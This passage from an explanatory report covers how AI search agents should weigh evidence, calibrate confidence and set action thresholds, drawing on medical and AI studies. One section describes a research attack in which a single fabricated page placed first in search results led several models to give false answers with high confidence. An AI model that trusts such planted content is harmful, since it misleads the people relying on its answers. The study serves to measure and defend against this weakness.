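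| Starting group | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 281 therapies tested in animals | Approval | 5% |
| 76 prominent animal findings | Confirmation in a randomised human trial | 37% |
| The findings among those 76 that had such a trial | Confirmation | 67% |
| 83 rodent injury drugs that reached human trials | New drug with approval for the same injury | 4% |

An agent needs a separate base rate for harm. Filipova and colleagues cite an industry comparison of toxic effects in animals and people, in which animal tests had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. A toxic effect in animals therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.16, or 3. The comparison's other figures imply that about 20% of the drugs were toxic in people. Finding a toxic effect in animals raised that probability to 43%, and finding none lowered it only to 14%.

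After considering the base rate, the agent should look for signs of bias. It needs to check each study's methods for randomisation, concealment, blinding and the number of animals, details that the first few hundred words in a search result seldom include. It should also check whether any study found no effect. If all eight of the foundation's experiments were small and successful, the agent should suspect that it is missing others. Even if the effect were real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, all eight would succeed only 17% of the time.

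Counting the laboratories and animal models behind a result is useful, but a high count can be falsely reassuring. NXY-059 would have passed this check, because it had worked in four species and its 11 publications had seven different first authors. The weaknesses in its evidence were in the methods, the timing and the outcome. For the foundation's compound, the agent should therefore record when the mice received it, how ill they were, and whether the researchers measured survival or only a change in tissue.

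### What researchers want from AI tools

*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, September 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who use this evidence. Five worked on turning animal research into treatments, and the others were basic researchers, regulators and animal welfare specialists. All were based in Switzerland and only one was a research scientist at a drug company, so the study is weak evidence of what the industry wants.

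The participants valued AI for finding and screening papers and for extracting details. They were much more cautious about letting it judge a study's quality. One described trained assessors debating for two to three hours whether a single study had a high or moderate risk of bias. Several wanted tools to separate the experiments within a paper, since one paper may contain both a sound experiment and a weak one. They also wanted each claim linked to the passage supporting it, and a statement of which databases and dates a search had covered.

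Links to sources make it easy to check what a tool found, but not what it missed. One participant said that coverage was the only part of the researchers' own prototype that was hard to verify. Another observed that negative results are missing from the record, so no search tool can find them. The drug company scientist worried that AI might consistently overstate how relevant animal evidence is to people. Checking citations would not catch that, because the cited studies could all be real and the numbers correct.

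### Twelve items from four mouse studies

In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a tool that could help with this problem. It uses a language model to divide documents into claims, evidence, objections and the assumptions that connect evidence to claims. In one example, a researcher examines whether adding a redesigned version of interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein, to an existing treatment helps cancer patients. The document collection contains four mouse studies, a large human trial and a review.

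The tool found 16 items supporting the claim and four opposing it. The researcher coloured the items by source and saw that 12 of the 16 came from the four mouse studies, each of which had tested a different redesign. The only supporting item from the human trial was an explanation of why the drug's designers expected it to work. The trial's results were evidence against the claim. Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the addition and 36.0% of those who did not, while severe side effects rose from 11.5% to 21.7% with the addition.

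An agent that counted items would have favoured the claim by four to one. Counting each mouse study only once, as with the echoes discussed earlier, would have helped, but four independent mouse studies would still have outnumbered one trial. The decisive problem was that the claim assumed success in mice predicts benefit in patients. None of the documents stated this assumption, so there was no passage to check. The tool marked it as inferred, and the researcher narrowed the claim to mice.

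Vink and colleagues wrote this case to demonstrate their tool, so it doesn't show how often users would catch such a mistake. The researcher in the case also had to decide to sort the evidence by source. An agent could do this routinely by labelling each item with the species or setting it came from before weighing the evidence.

### Beyond biomedicine

Selective publication and small samples can make results unreliable in any field that rewards striking findings. In *What have we learned?*, Rodgers and Collings (2021) discuss the cancer project alongside large replication efforts in psychology and economics. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015. Significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the average effect was half as large. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016 and confirmed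 11. An agent should therefore expect a surprising result from one small study to shrink, in any field.

Evidence outside animal research can also fail to address what a decision depends on. In another of Vink and colleagues' cases, an analyst asks whether the United States can end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The documents contain plenty of evidence that the country depends on China, but that evidence is about as likely whether or not the shortage will end in time, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The analyst needed evidence about how fast new factories could open, just as the stroke researchers needed evidence about late treatment and disability.

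An agent cannot use a 5% approval rate for therapies to estimate how often a teaching method that works in one school will work in another, and in many fields it will find no comparable rate to start from. Medical researchers can measure how often early findings fail because regulators demand large trials before approving a drug. But a company that copies a successful pilot scheme seldom runs a randomised trial of the copy, so an agent looking for the success rate of pilot schemes may find only the successes.

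## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The foundation's agent can turn its eight pages into a probability that the compound helps people, such as the 20% reached earlier. A failed human trial wouldn't make the 20% wrong, because a 20% chance of success means failure four times in five. Since one outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was accurate, someone has to compare many of the agent's probabilities with what happened to find out whether they are reliable.

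### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if the claims it states with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other confidence level it uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this strict definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who applied it to a weather forecaster's rain forecasts in 1982.

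An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This differs from accuracy, since an agent that always reports 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. Calibration also differs from discrimination, the ability to give true answers higher confidence than false ones. An agent that gets six of ten questions right and reports 60% confidence on each is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

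| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then average the bins' gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. For example, if two bins each hold half the answers and their gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

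The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers form 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 and the same confidence in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5.

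Other agents could give the same ten answers with different confidence.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The agent in the last row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. The Brier score ranks it below the overconfident agent because the score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. If an answer has probability p of being right and the agent reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Ten answers are too few for a real test, since one lucky guess would change a bin's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

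### Overconfidence on bad sources

An agent can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident when its sources are bad. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on each of 100 answers. It gets 76 of the 80 answers based on good sources right, but only 4 of the 20 based on bad sources. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because 80 of the 100 answers are right, yet it is 15 points underconfident when its sources are good and 60 points overconfident when they are bad. If it later works on a subject where half the sources are bad, it will be right 57.5% of the time and still report 80%. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for each level of evidence quality, which requires tests where they know which pages are false.

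Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, ran such a test on small open models. They gave the models a passage supporting the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in another, while confidence hardly changed. When the added passages were irrelevant, confidence rose.

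Liu and colleagues then trained models on about 2,000 examples that followed a set of rules. These included ignoring irrelevant passages and, when passages contradict each other, relying on what the model knew before searching. The training improved ECE by 10.9% on questions like those in the training set and by 8.0% on others. The second rule makes sense if the conflicting passages are equally credible, because their likelihood ratios then cancel out. If one source has a much better record, the rule discards useful evidence, and an agent has no earlier knowledge to rely on for events after its training.

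### One false page among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested what happens to a complete search agent when the first page it sees is false. They had GPT-5 write four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of which were unreliable by design. Because the people, laws and companies did not exist, agents could not answer from memory. The researchers also removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

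Each search returned ten results, and the agent could open any article in full. In the ordinary condition, the results depended only on relevance. In the other, the researchers put one false article, written for the question being asked, at the top of the first set of results. They changed nothing else, so the true articles were still available. Each of six models answered every question ten times in each condition and could use its tools for up to 100 rounds.

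| Model | Right, ordinary results | Right, one false page placed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls in the ordinary condition and 6.61 with the false page, so the conflict between sources led to almost no extra searching. The stated confidence of GPT-5 and the other models that could do the task stayed high, and their expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores got worse.

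One question was about the maximum fine for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The false page gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study and described the true figure as a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false page and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. Although it had seen no contradiction, 90% was too high for a single unconfirmed page, because the prompt had warned that articles might contain fabrications and advised comparing several. In some runs GPT-5's error was less justifiable, because it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

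People using the same search tool were right 98% of the time in the ordinary condition and 93% with the false page. The check used only 50 questions from one world, so the 93% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, though even the low end is far above 18%. Participants also appear to have seen the same questions in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer they had already found. Shah and Ozgur claim only that the check shows the questions were answerable.

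They suggest that agents trust the top-ranked result too much, but they tested only the first position, and rank made little difference in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. Their false pages may have misled agents mainly because the pages were specific and dismissed the right answer in advance.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Shah and Ozgur ran them with a short general prompt and no separate step for checking claims. The newest models may do much better, especially in products that include such a step. GPT-6 Sol's perfect use of source records in the experiment described earlier offers some support for this, but that experiment supplied the records, whereas here an agent has to search for a second source itself.

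### Whether searching raises confidence more than accuracy

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared how web search and a code interpreter, which runs the model's programs, affected a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested the model without tools, with instructions for using them, and after reinforcement learning with them. To make the comparison fair, they measured confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

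| Question set and tool | Accuracy: no tool | Accuracy: trained with tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Confidence when wrong: trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 88% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 86% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 97% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 97% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then become more confident simply because it has searched.

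On Natural Questions, search raised accuracy by 28 points but confidence in wrong answers by only 7. If the model was about as confident in its other answers, its average overconfidence fell from roughly 72 points to 53. On HotpotQA, where search helped less, the same assumption gives a slight rise, from 67 points to 70. So search can improve calibration on average while making the remaining errors harder to spot.

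Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Look It Up* (2025, since updated with tests from August 2026), Kale asked four commercial models 783 questions about older facts. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes this rise to overconfidence, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it is always certain. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident on many right answers or the figures contain an error, so the result is weak evidence about overconfidence.

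*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search consistently helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. The effect of search apparently depends on whether the web contains good answers, which an agent can't always know before it looks.

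Confidence figures that are too high can still be useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested models on BrowseComp, a set of very hard search questions, and found that none was right more than 53% of the time when it reported 90 to 94% confidence. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than double the overall average. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that take actions. All three of its methods for eliciting confidence gave figures too high to use as probabilities, but the figures helped separate successes from failures. The paper suggests that an agent asked for its confidence after choosing an action tends to justify the choice instead of criticising it.

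### Making confidence more accurate

The simplest remedy is to adjust an agent's stated confidence to match its past accuracy. If its past answers at 90 to 94% confidence were right 53% of the time, its user can read the next such figure as 53%. This needs no retraining, but it leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it doesn't help the agent tell right answers from wrong ones. It also works only while the mix of good and bad sources stays the same. A correction based on ordinary search results would be far off if somebody planted a false page at the top.

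Xuan and colleagues instead changed the reward in training. A natural choice is to give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty, (q − outcome)². The agent then does best by stating its confidence honestly, but it has little reason to attempt hard questions. An honest agent with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p². At p = 0.1 that is 0.01, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of only 0.09 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy was 22%, about half that of the version trained on accuracy alone.

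Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. Expected reward is highest when the agent reports a confidence of pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂), which equals p only if the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would do best to report 67%.

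With this reward, the same model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.30, its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.5%, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The rise in AUROC matters most because correcting the confidence scores afterwards could not have produced it. Calibration also improved on an unfamiliar question set and with live web search. Still, an ECE of 0.30 is poor, and the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters.

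Another approach is to check the evidence before the agent reports any confidence. The method in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) first keeps only the passages that probably come from the correct source. It sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, which uses past examples to limit how often the filter makes a mistake. A second model then estimates whether the answer is consistent with the remaining passages. This second step can catch an agent that misreads a good page, but it would miss GPT-4o's $8.7 million figure, which matched the page it had read, unless the filter had already removed that page.

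### Why scoring may reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that much confident error comes from the way developers score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their argument, which a version published in *Nature* in May 2026 repeats under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has three premises and a conclusion:

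1. Developers train and select models largely to do well on the leading benchmarks.
2. Most of those benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".
3. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
4. Training and selection therefore favour models that guess when they are unsure.

The third premise is arithmetic. A randomly guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. For the second premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

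The first premise, an empirical claim about developers, is easier to dispute, because companies also train models on people's preferences and run separate tests for invented facts. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests have little effect when many more benchmarks reward guessing. They also reproduce OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The figures show that something in the later training harmed calibration, but they don't show that benchmark scoring was the cause.

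Experiments that change the reward give better support for the claim that scoring causes guessing. When Yang and colleagues trained a small search agent with this kind of scoring, it almost stopped abstaining, as described earlier. Conversely, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These results make the claim plausible, but they don't show how much of the guessing in commercial models is due to scoring.

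Even if the argument is sound, it explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to report 90% confidence instead of 20%, because the figure doesn't affect the score. A model could guess at every question and label each answer a guess without lowering its score. The overconfidence of search agents therefore needs a further explanation, such as the lack of negative feedback that Xuan and colleagues describe.

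The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a benchmark is meant to draw answers only from models that are more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. By the same arithmetic as for EchoSpec's penalty, answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the 2025 paper prints 2, which fits a target of 67%) and 9 for 90%. Testers can then vary t and see whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises, without asking it for a percentage. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the same idea to models already in use by stating the payoffs in the prompt.

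Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong dose can kill someone and a wrong birthday seldom matters. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes in each use, but benchmark designers don't know how people will use a model.

Search only partly solves the problem. An agent can look up a birthday it never learned, but when the search finds nothing clear, the old scoring still rewards a guess. A penalty for wrong answers deters only agents that know they are unsure. GPT-4o gave the false fine with 90% confidence, so it would have answered even with a confidence target of 75%. Agents therefore need better calibration on bad sources as well as better scoring.

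### Equal probabilities on unequal evidence

A calibrated probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it leaves the probability unchanged or lowers it.

Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a teaching method will work in the next school that tries it. Before searching, it has no idea how often the method works, so it says 50%. Another agent also says 50%, but it has found forty good, independent studies in comparable schools, and the method worked in twenty of them. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the probability of success in the next school after s successes in n schools is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One more success moves the first agent's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, or 67%, and the second's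 from 21/42 to 22/43, or 51%.

The first agent should search, because the first study it finds could change its mind. The second would learn almost nothing from another study of the same kind. It would do better to ask how the twenty schools where the method worked differed from the others, or to decide based on the value of success and failure. Calibration tests can't distinguish the two agents, since half of each agent's 50% claims may well prove true. An agent should therefore report the evidence behind a probability along with the probability.

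Keynes found it hard to say how the weight of evidence should affect a choice. If the school must decide at once and nobody can learn more, standard decision theory treats both agents alike because they face the same gamble. Weight matters when there is still time to search or the decision can be reversed later.

### Whether GRADE ratings predict stable results

A high GRADE certainty rating implies, in part, that new studies are unlikely to change the conclusion. Researchers can test this the same way they test an agent's confidence. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) did so in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using 50 bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight trials and a final rating of high.

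For each body of evidence, the researchers pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, and wrote up the result as if the later trials did not exist. This produced 160 documents. Pairs of professional reviewers, working independently and without knowing the final result, rated each document using US guidance for applying GRADE. An early estimate counted as stable if it agreed with the final one on statistical significance and was similar in size. The researchers used three definitions of "similar".

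Gartlehner and colleagues had also surveyed 208 experts about how often estimates at each level should stay stable. The experts expected at least 86% of estimates rated high to stay stable, but 71% did under the strictest definition and 76% under the other two. They expected at most 33% of estimates rated "insufficient", the equivalent of GRADE's very low, to stay stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Only the moderate ratings matched expectations under all three definitions.

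The ratings also discriminated poorly between stable and unstable estimates. The researchers measured this with the C index, which, like AUROC, is the probability that a stable estimate had a better rating than an unstable one, with ties counting as half. It was between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than chance.

The disappointing result for high ratings is uncertain because only 17 of the 160 documents received one. The 71% figure represents 12 of those 17, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 87%. Nearly half of the 13 reviewers had used GRADE for at most five reviews, and more experienced reviewers might have done better. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* discloses that two of its authors are members of the GRADE Working Group and three co-wrote the guidance being tested, so the authors had little reason to make GRADE look bad.

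Estimates with the lowest ratings were surprisingly stable partly because of the study's design. The study included only bodies of evidence that ended with a high rating, which left out treatments whose early promise collapsed and questions that stayed unsettled. The final estimates also included the early trials, so some agreement was inevitable. An agent that finds a very low rating outside the study should therefore expect less than 54% of such estimates to hold. A pooled estimate can also stay the same for years and still be wrong if every trial shares the same bias.

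An agent should therefore not read a "very low" rating as a sign that the finding is false. The study also doesn't provide reliable percentages to attach to the ratings. To get those, researchers would have to track ratings of every level from the day reviewers made them, including ratings on questions where the evidence never became good.

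## How probable a claim must be before acting on it

An agent with a well-founded probability still has to decide whether to act on it. A 20% chance that a compound helps people may justify a human trial if success would be worth many times the trial's cost, but not if it would be worth barely more.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if the claim is true and loses C if it is false, with both measured against not acting. If the claim has probability p, the expected value of acting is

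pB − (1 − p)C

Not acting has an expected value of 0, so acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal, and it falls as the gain grows. Equivalently, the agent should act when the odds on the claim are higher than C/B, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

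Some decisions need very little evidence. The agent that gave a washing-machine seal a 20% chance of fitting went on to read a forum post about it. If the seal costs £5 and a good fit would leave the owner £45 better off after paying for it, the threshold for ordering is 5/50, or 10%. The agent's estimate was already above that, so it could have ordered the seal without reading the post.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning to medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi), the model assumes that the patient either has one particular illness or does not, and that an effective treatment exists. The benefit, B, is how much better off an ill patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm, H,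 is how much worse off the treatment leaves a patient who does not have the illness. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), the same formula with H in place of C.

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. For such cases, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should order the test and let its result decide only if the probability falls between the two.

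Suppose a treatment gains 4 units for an ill patient and loses 1 for a healthy one, so that the threshold without a test is 20%. A test detects 90% of ill patients, wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and carries risks equivalent to a loss of 0.05. Testing, then treating only those who test positive, has an expected value of

0.9 × 4p − 0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.05

Testing has a higher value than withholding treatment, which is valued at 0, when p is above 4%. It has a higher value than treating everyone, which is valued at 4p − (1 − p), when p is below 65%. The doctor should therefore test patients whose probability of illness is between 4% and 65%. A riskier test narrows this range. If the test's own risks reach 0.64 units, the two thresholds meet at 20% and testing is never worthwhile.

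A search agent can run another search where a clinician would order a test. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the two-threshold model assumes tests give a yes or no, although many give a graded result, and that this simplification leads to too little testing. Search results are also graded, since a page can support a claim strongly, weakly or not at all.

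The formula requires the agent to keep the probability separate from the stakes. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe how medical users can mix them up when they define a disease by the event that a treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. That event can then enter the model twice, in both the probability and the stakes. Agents can make a similar error by allowing for the stakes twice. If an agent lowers a 13% estimate to 9% because a mistake would be expensive, and then applies a 10% threshold that already includes that expense, it will turn down a worthwhile project.

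### The foundation's decision

Suppose the foundation's agent traces all eight pages to one press release with a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability that the compound works in mice is then 31%, and the probability that it helps people is 7.5%. The trial would gain 9 units if the compound helps people and lose 1 if it doesn't, so the threshold for funding it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 7.5%, the expected value of funding is 0.075 × 9 − 0.925 × 1, or −0.25 units, so the agent should not fund the trial.

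| How the agent reads the eight pages | Probability it acts on | Expected value it calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report about mice | 7.5% | −0.25 | Do not fund |
| Two independent reports about mice | 13.5% | +0.35 | Fund |
| Eight independent reports about mice | About 20% | +1.0 | Fund |
| One report about people | 31% | +2.1 | Fund |
| Eight independent reports about people | Over 99.9% | +9.0 | Fund |

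Either mistake alone would reverse the decision. Mistaking even one copy among the eight pages for a second study raises the probability to 13.5%. To reach 10% for people, the agent would need to be at least 44% sure about mice, which requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 7.2.

The same evidence can justify a smaller commitment. Suppose the foundation can pay a fee for the right to join a later trial. Paying it would lose 0.1 units if the compound does not help people and gain 2.4 if it does, so the threshold is 0.1/2.5, or 4%. At a probability of 7.5%, the fee is worth paying, with an expected value of about +0.09. Before the search, the probability was 3.8%, just below the threshold, so the press release was useful even though it could not justify the trial.

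If the foundation can choose only one of the two, being able to pay the fee instead also raises the trial's threshold. Compared with paying the fee, funding the trial gains 6.6 more units if the compound helps people and loses 0.9 more if it does not, so the threshold becomes 0.9/7.5, or 12%. An agent that compares each action only with doing nothing may pick one that passes its threshold but is worse than a cheaper alternative.

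### From certainty to recommendation in GRADE

Guideline panels also move from evidence to action without calculating a probability. Under GRADE, they rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when a treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh its undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The panel considers benefits, harms, burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity matter most when the decision is about a whole population.

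Whether a recommendation is strong or conditional indicates how much a doctor should involve the patient. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that nearly all well-informed patients would choose a strongly recommended treatment. Most would also choose a conditionally recommended one, but a minority would not, typically because their values differ. An agent that finds a conditional recommendation should therefore ask about the user's values before acting on it.

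When evidence is of low certainty, panels normally make a conditional recommendation, because they can rarely be sure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. GRADE allows five exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes them as situations in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence showed its recommendation was wrong. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) gives further examples.

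| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, uncertain benefit | Oseltamivir for avian flu | Give the drug |
| Uncertain benefit, established harm | Anaesthetic injected behind the eye for cataract surgery | Do not inject; anaesthetise the surface |
| Benefits probably similar, one option clearly safer or cheaper | A stomach lymphoma linked to bacterial infection | Antibiotics instead of radiation or surgery |
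| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly riskier | Hormones for a mild thyroid deficiency | Do not give hormones |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Do not give testosterone |

The threshold formula justifies these exceptions. Avian flu kills many patients, and there was no effective alternative to oseltamivir. If the possible benefit is 99 times as large as the harm from side effects, the threshold is 1%, and even indirect evidence from seasonal flu can be enough. Testosterone probably improves quality of life in men who lack it, but weak evidence suggests that it helps prostate cancer spread. That possible harm is so large that the treatment would need very strong evidence of safety. In both cases the panel can be confident in its decision even though it is unsure of the treatment's effect.

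Panels often make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence outside these exceptions. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the main US heart and cancer organisations, which use their own grading systems, and found 354 such recommendations. Only 66 (19%) fitted one of the five situations. When the heart panels relied on expert consensus, 113 of their 115 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence favoured an intervention.

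*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of Irish national guidelines, found a much better fit. Roughly seven in ten of 78 such recommendations matched an exception, most often the one for life-threatening situations. But the researchers had to work out the matches, because none of the guidelines cited an exception as its reason.

A recommendation that fits no exception can still be good advice. Yao and colleagues class as inappropriate, for example, a recommendation that doctors calculate a patient's individual risks before heart-valve surgery. Few trials have probably tested this, but the calculation takes little effort and could prevent a serious mistake, so the probability of benefit needed to justify it is low. The lesson for an agent is only that it can't infer from the word "strong" that the evidence is strong, and has to look up the certainty rating separately.

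### Does accepting a claim require a value judgment?

Since the threshold depends on the stakes, two people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether it is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, concluded that science itself cannot be free of values. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

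1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept one a scientist must decide that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People should demand far more confidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. The formula gives a threshold of 99.9% for the drug if passing a lethal one is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, and 50% for the buckles if passing a defective batch is as bad as discarding a sound one. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

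In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let each user decide, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. That evidence may be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so it doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be. A single verdict for every use would be either too lax for the doctor or too strict for the vet, who would then throw away usable vaccine.

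Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This seems right about belief, since a person can be 90% confident of something without first deciding how confident to be. It is less convincing about a written report, whose author has to choose a figure. Jeffrey admitted that his view faced serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also acknowledged that textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

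Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, moved the dispute to an earlier stage. Using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, Douglas argued that the consequences of error matter when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret their results. For example, a pathologist may have to classify borderline growths in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin. Counting them as tumours risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a real danger. Scientists can't avoid this choice by reporting only a probability, because the choice changes the data used to calculate it. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* likewise holds that weighing errors is part of formulating the evidence.

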